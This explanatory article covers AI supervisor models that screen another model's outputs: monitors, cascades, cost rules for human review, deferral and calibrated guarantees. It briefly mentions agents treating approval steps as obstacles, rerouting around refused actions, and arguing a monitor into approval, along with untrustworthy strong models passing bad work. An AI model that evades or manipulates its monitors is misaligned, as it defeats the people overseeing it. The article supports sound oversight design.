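# Using a stronger or more trusted AI model to decide which automated outputs need review

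## What does a supervisor model do, and why not have people review everything?

A supervisor model is an AI model that checks another model's work and decides which outputs can go ahead, which need correcting and which a person should see. Developers have used supervisor models to check coding agents, automated code changes and AI tutors.

Suppose a company uses a language model to draft 100,000 customer replies a day, but its support staff can read only 3,000. The model that writes the drafts is the deployed model, the one whose outputs or actions need checking. The staff are the human reviewers. The supervisor model receives every draft and picks out the ones a person should review.

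Without the supervisor model, the staff could only read a sample. Suppose 2,000 of the day's replies contain a serious error, such as a wrong refund amount or a promise the company cannot keep. A random sample of 3,000 replies would include about 60 of them. The other 1,940 or so would reach customers, and catching them all by hand would take more than thirty times as many staff.

The company is invented, but real systems work at this scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers for large codebases were scarce even before AI agents began proposing changes. Machine judgement is cheap by comparison. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li,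 Miao and colleagues (2026) paid about $12 per 1,000 judgements for GPT-6 and about four cents per 1,000 for the cheapest judge they tested. At those rates, checking all 100,000 replies would cost about $1,200 a day with GPT-6 or under $5 with the cheapest judge. Hiring more readers also has the problem that attention fades. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, approve 97% of the permission requests it shows them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

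### Accept, block or escalate

The supervisor can accept a draft, block it, or escalate it. An accepted draft goes to the customer. A blocked draft usually goes back to the deployed model with a reason, so that the model can try again. An escalated draft goes to a more expensive judge, either a stronger model or a person. A cascade is a chain of judges in which each one forwards only the cases it has flagged or is unsure of.

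All three happen in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a supervisor that checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. The supervisor either lets an action run or sends it back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and calls the user. OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. The agent took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no permission. The supervisor reviewed the other 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. It approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found another way in four of the seven cases and stopped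 and asked in the other three.

Blocking is attractive when the deployed model can retry, because a mistaken block then does little harm. But the supervisor's rejection must actually stop the work. Jarmak distinguishes a gate, which controls whether the work can proceed, from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work continues. Adding a supervisor also need not expand what the deployed model is allowed to do. OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant."

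People still do some of the work when a model supervises. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), in which a model reviews AI tutors' output, treats automated review as a safeguard that doesn't guarantee quality. It recommends that people set the quality thresholds, write the escalation rules and periodically audit the results. In the customer-reply case, an audit would include reading some accepted replies as well as the escalated ones.

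### "Higher-order" and "teacher"

The supervisor evaluates another model's work. After the deployed model writes a reply to the customer, the supervisor judges whether the company can rely on it, without having to write a better one.

There are good reasons to separate doing a task from reviewing it. As Trębacz and colleagues point out in their account of Auto-review, an agent trained to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether to approve. Checking can also take less work than doing the task. Writing a correct code change often requires a broad search, while a few targeted tests may be enough to show that a bad one is wrong.

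Being good at a task does not guarantee being good at judging it, though. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly, but judged wrongly after reading other models' answers. GPT-4 has long been superseded, but anyone choosing a supervisor should still test it on judging, because its scores on the underlying task may not carry over.

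"Higher-order supervisor" is a description, not the name of an established method, and the field has no settled term for the role. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) uses the term "verifier", while other work uses "judge", "monitor" or "reviewer".

"Teacher" has an older and narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed a way to compress what a group of large models has learned into one small model that is easier to deploy. In the current form, which *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) follows, a strong model labels the training examples and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce the labels. This again helps when there are too many items for people to label by hand, as with the comment streams of millions of items in *A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation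 Labeling* (2026).

The customer-reply company might do the same. A large model marks a few tens of thousands of old replies as good or bad, a small model trains on the result, and the small model goes to work because it is cheap to run. The large model has already applied the company's standard to thousands of cases and is probably better at applying it than its student, so it is a natural candidate to check the student later. In that role it is a teacher model: a supervisor stronger than the deployed model, which often also supplied its training labels. (The student can do the screening too, as at Pinterest, where Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, keep the teacher offline.)

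*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* did not use its teacher model to label the test set, because testing against the teacher's labels would measure agreement with the teacher, not correctness. Using the teacher to check live outputs has the same problem. If the teacher misread the company's rule on late deliveries, the student learned the misreading, and the teacher will approve it. Shared errors are mistakes that the deployed model and the supervisor both make on the same items.

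### More capable, more trusted or more independent

That catch is easy to overlook because people prefer using one model to check another for three different reasons, which they tend not to distinguish.

One reason to use a stronger model as the supervisor is that it should notice more. In OpenAI's tests of Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at working out what the user had intended.

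The company may also have better grounds to trust the supervisor to do its job as intended, because it has a longer record or has gone through more testing. The trusted model can be the weaker of the two, such as an older, smaller model that the company has run for years without incident. Capability can't replace trust, since a strong model inclined to let bad work through would be good at that too. In explaining why OpenAI checks AI-written code, Trębacz and colleagues write that one cannot assume code-generating systems are "trustworthy or correct". A checker therefore needs to be capable enough to catch incorrect code, and the company needs reason to trust it when the code may be untrustworthy.

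The supervisor also needs to be independent, meaning that its mistakes fall on different items from the deployed model's. A supervisor that misjudges one bad reply in ten at random lets through 200 of the 2,000 bad replies. But a supervisor using the same outdated refund policy as the deployed model lets through every reply based on that policy, even if it judges the rest well.

Real systems mix these properties. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the reviewer is capable but hardly independent. Anthropic's supervisor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same model family as the agent, but Anthropic gave it a different kind of independence by withholding the agent's explanations. The supervisor receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so the agent can't argue for approval.

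*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector for hidden instructions in retrieved documents. A teacher model from the Qwen family labels the training data, then a larger model from the Nemotron family labels every record again without seeing the teacher's answer. The small student model trains only on records where the two agree, and the rest are held for separate adjudication. The design is sensible, but because the second judge is both larger and from another family, we can't tell from the agreement rate alone which difference makes it a useful check. *AI Annotation Orchestration* offers a cleaner comparison, in which a model rechecks its own labels in one condition and a different model rechecks them in another.

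### Measuring the supervisor's mistakes

A supervisor will make two kinds of mistakes: flagging good replies and accepting bad ones. Suppose the company's supervisor blocks nothing and escalates every reply it flags. Of the day's 100,000 replies, it flags 2,780, of which 1,800 are bad and 980 are good. It accepts the other 97,220, including 200 bad ones.

| Term | Meaning | In the customer-reply case |
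|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all outputs that are bad before any checking | 2,000 of 100,000, or 2% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | Share of bad outputs that the supervisor lets through | 200 of 2,000, or 10% |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate) | Share of good outputs that the supervisor flags | 980 of 98,000, or 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are in fact bad | 1,800 of 2,780, or 65% |
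| Confidence | Probability the judge gives to its own verdict | The supervisor rates a reply "acceptable" with probability 0.97 |
| Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right | Of 1,000 replies rated acceptable at 0.97, about 970 should be good |
| Threshold | Score at which an output is accepted instead of sent for review | Replies at 0.95 or above go out; staff read the rest |
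| Coverage | Share of outputs the judge settles without escalating | 97,220 of 100,000, or 97% |

The staff now read 2,780 replies and find 1,800 bad ones, where a random sample of 3,000 would have turned up about 60.

This result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If it rises from 1% to 5%, the supervisor flags 4,900 good replies along with the 1,800 bad ones. The total of 6,700 is more than twice what the staff can read. Good replies are so numerous that even a small false-alarm rate can mean most of the flagged replies are good.

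The base rate matters almost as much. If only 200 of the day's replies were bad and the supervisor's two error rates stayed the same, it would flag 180 bad replies and 998 good ones, and its precision would fall from 65% to 15%. Low base rates are common. Under 1% of the advertisements in Google's production traffic are clickbait, according to Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) track the share of daily views that goes to content that breaks a policy, and they describe such violations as often rare.

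Misses and false alarms also trade off against each other. The supervisor in Claude Code works in two stages, a fast filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic found that the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real dangerous actions, but one would expect misses to rise as false alarms fall.

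An operator chooses a point on that trade-off by setting a threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) describes a system that acts on an output *x* when its confidence *c(x)* is at least *t*, and otherwise falls back on something safer, such as manual review. Raising *t* lowers coverage, but it makes the accepted outputs more reliable only if outputs with higher confidence are more often right. Language models are frequently overconfident when asked for their own confidence.

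### Where the idea comes from

The problem is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. In the two-answer version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), if declining is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when one of the answers has a probability above 0.8. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates the predictor, which answers, from the rejector, which identifies where the predictor is likely to be wrong. A supervisor model is in effect a rejector made from a second full model. Work on "learning to defer", beginning with Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2017), also considers how good the person receiving the case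 is.

Language models made it possible to write the standard in ordinary words. An LLM judge is a language model asked to grade or compare outputs against written criteria. Zheng and colleagues, who first studied this approach systematically, found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. They also found that judges favoured whichever answer came first, and longer answers over better ones. Picking the answer people prefer is easier than deciding whether a particular reply is safe to send. More recently, developers have built decision models, which are cheap models that return probabilities over a set of permitted answers instead of writing text. Li and colleagues treat the highest probability as the model's confidence, accept the verdict if it clears a threshold, and send the remaining cases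 to a stronger judge.

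## Which outputs should be sent for review?

A review is worth paying for when the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong output goes out, *r* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *c* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it falls to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, and the company pays *c*. The review prevents an expected loss of *prL*, so the output should go to a reviewer when

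*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs the customer-reply company $2, a wrong reply costs it $200, and its staff correct 70% of the wrong replies they read. A review then pays when the chance of an error is above 2 / (0.7 × 200), or 1.4%. If the staff correct only 20% of wrong replies, the threshold rises to 5%. Fewer reviews are worth paying for when reviewers are weak, because each review prevents less loss.

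The threshold also depends on how much an error would cost. With the better reviewers, a reply is worth reviewing at a 0.14% chance of error if the error could cost $2,000, but only at 14% if it could cost $20. A company that applies a single threshold to all its replies will review too many where an error would cost little and too few where it would cost a lot.

Chow's 1970 rule is the version with a perfect reviewer. If *r* is 1, the threshold is simply *c*/*L*.

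### Reviewers also spoil good outputs

A reviewer may "correct" a refund amount that was right. Let *s* be the chance that a review turns a correct output into a wrong one. The expected benefit of the review is now *prL* − (1 − *p*)*sL*, and it exceeds *c* when

*p* > (*c*/*L* + *s*) / (*r* + *s*).

For a $2 review and a $200 loss, the chance of error has to be above:

| | Spoils no correct replies | Spoils 1% | Spoils 3% |
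|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer corrects 70% of wrong replies | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Reviewer corrects 20% of wrong replies | 5.0% | 9.5% | 17.4% |

Spoiling just 1% of correct replies roughly doubles the threshold, because most replies are correct and the reviewer has many chances to spoil one.

When the reviewer is a stronger model, spoiling can matter far more than the price. GPT-6 costs only about 1.2 cents a reply. If it corrected 70% of errors and spoiled nothing, it would be worth running on any reply with more than about one chance in 12,000 of being wrong. If it spoiled 1% of correct replies, the threshold would be back at 1.4%. (This counts a spoiled reply as a full $200 loss. A mistaken block that only makes the deployed model try again costs much less.)

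In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a simpler rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If a share *h* of items is still wrong after review, regardless of their risk beforehand, review is worthwhile when *p* is above *h* + *c*/*L*. With *h* at 1%, the company's threshold would be 2%. A single error rate is easier to estimate than two, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake reviewers are making. Lonkar recommends reporting separately how often reviewers accept a machine's error and how often they change something that was right.

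Review can also cost too much to be worthwhile for most outputs. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a 2026 paper on content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues put the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer is worth using only when the moderation model has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. They trained a small model to predict whether the moderation model's answer was correct and sent the doubtful cases for review. For GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, they report that this cut the cost of moderating a set of English texts from $127 with no review to $38.

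Most of that saving comes from double counting. The paper's formula charges the full cost of every missed error and also subtracts that cost whenever a reviewer catches one. The published figures imply a cost of about 85 cents per mistake and 54 cents per review, with 148 escalations catching about 100 of the 150 errors. Paying for those reviews and the 50 missed errors comes to about $123, barely less than the $127 cost of reviewing nothing. The cost rule also implies a small saving, because about 68% of the escalated items were wrong, only slightly above the break-even point of 64%. The trained predictor still did better than a simpler confidence score, which needed 331 escalations to catch about the same number of errors.

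### From one output to 100,000

A supervisor can divide the replies into a group where errors are common and a group where they are rare, even though nobody knows *p* for a single reply. Suppose 1% of the company's 100,000 replies are bad, and the supervisor misses 10% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 bad replies and 4,950 of the 99,000 good ones. The staff receive 5,850 replies, of which about 15% are bad, and the other 100 bad replies go out without review.

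If the reviewers recognise 70% of the flagged bad replies, they stop 630. A random sample of 5,850 replies would include about 58 bad ones, and the reviewers would stop about 41 of them.

At $2 a review, either approach costs $11,700. Reading the flagged replies prevents $126,000 of losses, while reading at random prevents about $8,200 and so loses money. The cost rule gives the same answer without the arithmetic, because the base rate of 1% is below the 1.4% threshold and the 15% in the flagged group is far above it. Reading the accepted replies to catch the last 100 errors wouldn't pay either, since only about one in 940 is bad. (Auditing the supervisor is a separate reason to read some of them.)

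370 bad replies still reach customers. The supervisor missed 100 of them, and the reviewers saw the other 270 and let them through. A perfect supervisor would also send those 100 to the reviewers, who would stop 70. With the existing supervisor, raising the reviewers' catch rate from 70% to 80% would stop 90. A company that tunes only its supervisor may therefore be working on the smaller problem, though it would have to measure how often its reviewers actually catch errors to know.

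If reviewers also spoil 1% of the good replies they read, they create about 50 new errors among the flagged replies, for a net reduction of 580 errors. In the random sample, they would create about 58 errors and stop 41, so the company would be better off without that review even if it were free.

### When a warning is worth showing

A false alarm can cost more than the time it takes to read. Trębacz and colleagues give the calculation behind OpenAI's code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes. They want comments that maximise

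P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

An engineer has to check every comment, right or wrong, and a false alarm does further harm. Say catching a real bug early saves $50, checking a comment takes $5 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm does another $10 of harm. The comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. For a problem worth $6, the threshold rises to 94%, and for one worth less than $5, the comment isn't worth showing even if it is certain to be right. Trębacz and colleagues make this point about stylistic comments, such as one noting a typo in somebody's personal research notebook.

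The formula favours precision because false alarms enter it twice, as checking time and as damage. It leaves out the problems missed when people bypass a tool because it is slow or noisy. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall (the share of real problems found) in return for comments that engineers would trust, and engineers now change their code after 52.7% of the comments. During training, when no person has to read the alarms, OpenAI prefers over-sensitive checks.

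The customer-reply company would face a similar choice if it could replace its supervisor with one that catches only 80% of bad replies but wrongly flags only 1% of good ones. The replacement would flag 1,790 replies instead of 5,850, and 45% of its flagged replies would be bad. If staff catch 70% of the bad replies they review, they would stop 560 errors, 70 fewer than with the original supervisor. At $200 per error, the original is still the better choice, because its 4,060 extra reviews cost $8,120 and prevent $14,000 of losses. But this assumes that staff read just as carefully when they have 5,850 replies to review as when they have 1,790. If reading so many good replies lowers their catch rate from 70% to 62%, they would stop about as many errors with the replacement while reading less than a third as many replies.

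### Learning to defer

So far we have assumed that a reviewer's catch rate is the same for every output. In practice it varies from case to case, and it may be low on the same cases that confuse the model.

Suppose the company receives two types of query. On type A, the deployed model is right 80% of the time and a person 82%. On type B, the model is right 90% of the time and a person 99%. If the company sends people the queries the model is least sure about, it will send type A, and 1,000 reviews will add about 20 correct replies. Reviewing 1,000 type B queries instead would add about 90.

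Research on learning to defer studies when a model should pass a case to another decision-maker. Earlier work on the reject option set a fixed penalty for declining to answer. Madras and colleagues instead used the loss that the next decision-maker would incur on each case, and proved that the two approaches are equivalent when this loss is the same for every case. Their example is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Ordinarily it should pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even when it is uncertain. Likewise, if the doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

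In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) stated the best rule for the case where only accuracy counts. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on the input as the model's best answer is. To train a system to do this, they added "defer" to the list of possible answers. On each example, the training loss rewarded the model for putting probability on the correct answer and, if the expert got that example right, also on "defer". They proved that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises this loss follows the best rule.

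Mozannar and Sontag show that when a model is too simple to learn everything, it can be better to train it together with the deferral rule than to estimate its accuracy and the expert's separately and compare the two. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, which has complicated patterns. A simple model trained on both groups fits neither. If the model is trained together with the deferral rule, the larger group can go to the expert while the model learns the smaller one well.

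A company that adds a supervisor to an existing model can't get that second benefit, because the model is already fixed, but it can still learn who should handle each case. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call this the two-stage setting and extend it to several experts with different costs, which may be people or stronger models. They also fix a weakness in the 2020 training loss, which could fail to produce a perfect division of labour even when the model was capable of one.

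The main practical obstacle is getting enough data to learn where a reviewer is better than the model. This requires the reviewer's answers on many cases, including those the model handles well. Standard methods query every expert on every training example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that queries at most one expert per example, choosing the examples on which the remaining candidate deferral rules disagree most. It matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the queries.

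Even a rough estimate of whether a human or an algorithm will do better on each case can help. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from photographs. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm on about 4%. The researchers ranked the images by the expected human error minus the expected algorithm error, gave the algorithm those where its advantage was largest, and left the rest to doctors. The error rate fell to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, and the time this saved let several doctors look at each of the hard ones. Part of the gain came from these second opinions, and a company would get that part only if it used the saved time on the remaining cases.

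Sometimes no reviewer has an advantage because the rules don't settle the case. Bachar and colleagues let their moderation model answer that either the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. They propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using cases where the policy was inconclusive to update it. In the cost rule, *r* is close to zero for a reply about late deliveries if the company has never decided what it owes for them.

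### When there are too many to review

The company's staff can read only 3,000 replies a day, and the supervisor in the example flags 5,850. Nearly all of those may pass the cost rule, but reviewing one now takes time that could go to another. The company should rank the replies by expected benefit per minute of review and work down the list until the time runs out. The threshold is then the benefit of the last reply staff have time to review, which can be far above $2.

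In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of ranking outputs for review. They built a set of 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them with deliberate errors, and allowed 144 reviews. The first method ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The second multiplied that likelihood by how easily a reviewer could fix the error and by how serious it was. The full formula also divides by the cost of the review, which was the same for every answer in this test. Almost all the answers selected by each method were wrong, but the evidence supplied a definite correction for about 43 of those selected by the first method and 102 of those selected by the second. Of all the wrong answers in the set, 88% were left uncorrected with the first method and 72% with the second.

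Despite the improvement, the second queue left more error unread than the first when errors were weighted by seriousness. It included nearly all the wrong numbers, which are easy to fix, but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. Park and colleagues also give no credit for withholding a bad answer that the reviewer can't repair. The customer-reply company can withhold a reply, so ease of repair should matter less to its staff than it does in this test.

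Any such ranking depends on the estimate of risk. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, reports that when people could check 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, ranking them by a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors than ranking them by a score from the model's own output. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe caught 12 points more. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose outputs were already informative, the probe did no better than a combination of output scores.

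Reviewing the least confident cases first can fail altogether when circumstances change. Doku tested confidence thresholds on film recommendations, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. When the problem was a shortage of ratings, accuracy rose almost steadily as the threshold rose. But when tastes had changed over time, raising the threshold reduced accuracy as often as leaving out predictions at random, because many old ratings made the system confident about preferences that people no longer had. Confidence measures that took account of recency or disagreement between several models helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Similarly, a supervisor that has seen thousands of replies under last year's refund policy could be confident in judgments that are now out of date.

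### When the queue grows

A fixed daily allowance is a simplification because unread cases carry over to the next day. If the company flags 5,850 replies a day and reads 3,000, the backlog grows by 2,850 a day, and a reply flagged on Friday waits behind everything left over from the week. Sending one more case therefore delays the later ones, and the decision to send it should take that delay into account.

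*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best policy for this situation. In its main tests, a small Qwen model answers each question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. The system either returns the most common answer or puts the question in a queue for an expert who is always right. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. One question arrives each round, but the expert has only a 35% chance of finishing a review in that time, and the queue holds at most eight questions.

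The best policy is to defer when the expected loss from an error exceeds the price of the review plus the expected loss from the delay it causes. If the expert reviewed every case instantly, a question would be worth deferring at a 25% chance of error. With the slower expert, the threshold is at least 31% even when the queue is empty. It rises with every question already waiting, so a long queue can make it better not to defer an answer that would otherwise be sent for review.

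Saketos and colleagues measure each policy by its regret, the extra loss it accumulates compared with an ideal policy that already knows how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. They tested three Qwen models on two sets of maths questions and one of medical questions. On eight of the nine combinations, policies that ignored the queue had 24 to 450 times the regret of the best policy that took it into account. On the ninth, the model was right 95% of the time, so the queue was nearly always empty. The expert in these tests could handle only about a third of the arriving cases. When the expert finished every case at once, policies that ignored the queue did as well as their queue-aware counterparts. In a separate simulation, raising the expert's chance of finishing a case in each round from 20% to 100% increased the share of questions answered correctly from 77% to 99%.

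The policy also has to estimate the model's accuracy while it runs, and it can check an answer only by sending the question to the expert. If the model happens to be right in the first few reviews at some level of confidence, a policy that relies on the running average stops sending those cases, so it gets no further evidence to correct an overly optimistic estimate. Over 100 runs with one of the models on competition maths, the regret of such a policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, depending largely on early luck. Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which stays low until enough reviews have come back.

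The customer-reply company will have the same problem if its staff read only the replies that the supervisor flags. Their corrections will show which flags were false alarms, but the company won't learn about the bad replies that the supervisor accepted until customers complain.

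## Can the supervisor's confidence be turned into a guarantee?

The rules for choosing what to review depend on *p*, the chance that an output is wrong. The company can estimate *p* only from its supervisor's confidence score, which may be far off. But if people label a sample of cases, the company can choose a threshold for the score and show, with a stated degree of certainty, that the error rate among accepted verdicts is below a target. This guarantee covers only the average accepted verdict, on cases that resemble the sample, and a verdict counts as right when it matches the people's labels.

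### Getting a confidence score from a judge

A language model computes a probability for every word it could write next. If a judge has to answer "A" or "B", the probability of the answer it picks can serve as its confidence. Decision models return these label probabilities directly. With ordinary language models, the company can get them only if the provider makes them available, and access is shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned the probabilities, Google's Gemini models stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

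The company can instead ask the judge to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which works with any model, or it can measure the agreement among repeated answers, as Saketos and colleagues did. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a variant called simulated annotators. This method prompts the judge five times, each time with five examples of how one particular person chose between two answers, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the judge's choice depends on whose examples it has read, the average is near 50% and the confidence is low.

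A judge's choice can also depend on something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge compare the two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, and the comparison counts as uncertain.

### Calibration and ranking

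Expected calibration error measures how far a judge's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, one groups the verdicts by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a judge gives 600 verdicts a confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right, and gives another 400 a confidence of 75% and gets 60% right. The gaps are 5 and 15 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 9 points.

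AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Ranking matters more than calibration for setting a threshold, because moving the threshold can't fix a bad ranking. A judge that is right 80% of the time could give every verdict a confidence of 0.8. Its calibration error would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold could separate its good verdicts from its bad ones. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives an example of the opposite problem, in which a model assigns every faulty output a failure score of 0.40 and every good output 0.10. The usual cut-off of 0.50 catches none of the faulty outputs, while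 a cut-off of 0.30 separates the two groups perfectly. A few labelled cases are enough to correct a badly placed scale like this one.

In practice, a model's confidence can be well calibrated but useless for ranking its verdicts. Badshah and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, on three sets of human preferences. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 6 to 10 points, better than the 9 to 19 points of its label probabilities. But its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.49, so it didn't help find the wrong verdicts, while the label probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.74.

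Stated confidence has since become much more useful. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 to state a probability for each permitted answer, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.91 on three benchmarks. Hsiao compared stated confidence with scores computed from label probabilities on four OpenAI models that judged summaries. On the criteria people disagree about, stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while label probabilities held up better with the two older models. The comparison used one dataset, and it covered only OpenAI's models because current Claude and Gemini models don't return label probabilities.

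Newer models are not always better calibrated, however. When Hsiao asked AI judges whether texts were faithful to their sources, GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of 12.7 points, compared with 8.0 for the much older GPT-4o. Prompts that warned the judges they had been overconfident in the past and told them to argue for both answers before deciding reduced these errors to 9.1 and 4.1. The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

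Repeated judgements also help. With GPT-4 as the judge of chatbot answers, simulating several annotators by prompting with examples of people's choices cut the calibration error of the label probabilities from 22 points to 9.5 and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. When Jung and colleagues replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, the error was 11.3 points and the AUROC 0.71, so most of the gain came from averaging over several different prompts and only a little from imitating particular people. Averaging judgements over both orders of the answers takes less computation and may work better. In tests by Badshah and colleagues with Qwen2.5-14B, it gave an AUROC of 0.78 on one dataset, against 0.60 for five simulated annotators.

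### From a score to a guarantee

Suppose the customer-reply company's deployed model writes two drafts of each reply and a judge picks the better one. The company wants the judge's picks to match its staff's at least 95% of the time. *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, provides a procedure for this.

The staff first choose the better draft in each pair of a random sample of, for example, 500 pairs, called the calibration set. The company then sets a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.99, and counts the pairs on which the judge reaches it and how many of those judgments disagree with the staff. The observed disagreement rate could be low by luck, so the company computes an upper bound on the true rate. With *k* disagreements among *n* accepted pairs, the bound is the largest rate *R* for which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer disagreements is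 at least δ. Here δ is the risk of being wrong that the company will tolerate. Jung and colleagues use the exact binomial probability and set δ at 10%.

If the bound is below the target, the company lowers the threshold a little and repeats the calculation. It stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the last one that passed. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Threshold | Pairs accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
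|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

At 0.90 the observed rate is within the 5% target, but the bound exceeds it, so the company uses 0.95. It can then be 90% certain that the judge's accepted picks disagree with the staff less than 5% of the time. The fixed order matters because a company that tried many thresholds and kept whichever one passed would be much more likely to choose one that passed by chance.

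The judge settles only 200 of the 500 pairs at this threshold, or 40%. To settle more, the company can pass the rest to a stronger judge with its own threshold, calibrated on the same labelled pairs. This is the cascade in *Trust or Escalate*. Any pairs the last judge doesn't settle go to people.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries, with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the judges. They set a target of 90% agreement with people, used 500 items for calibration, and repeated the test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data. On average, the cascade accepted a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs, and GPT-4 made fewer than half of those verdicts. The accepted verdicts met the agreement target in 90.8% of the runs, very close to the guaranteed rate of 90%.

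Simpler methods met the target much less often. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 settled 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of runs. Choosing the lowest threshold at which GPT-4's observed disagreement rate was under 10%, without the upper bound, settled 57.7% of the pairs, slightly more than the cascade, but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

Newer models have long since replaced all three judges, and the share of cases that current models could settle would be different. The procedure works with any judge because it requires only a score and a set of labels. With a weak judge, the company accepts fewer cases at the same target. In a test on chatbot answers with a target of 80%, a cascade without GPT-4 settled 68% of the pairs, compared with 78% for one that included it. The cascade without GPT-4 cost about an eighth as much as sending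 every pair to GPT-4.

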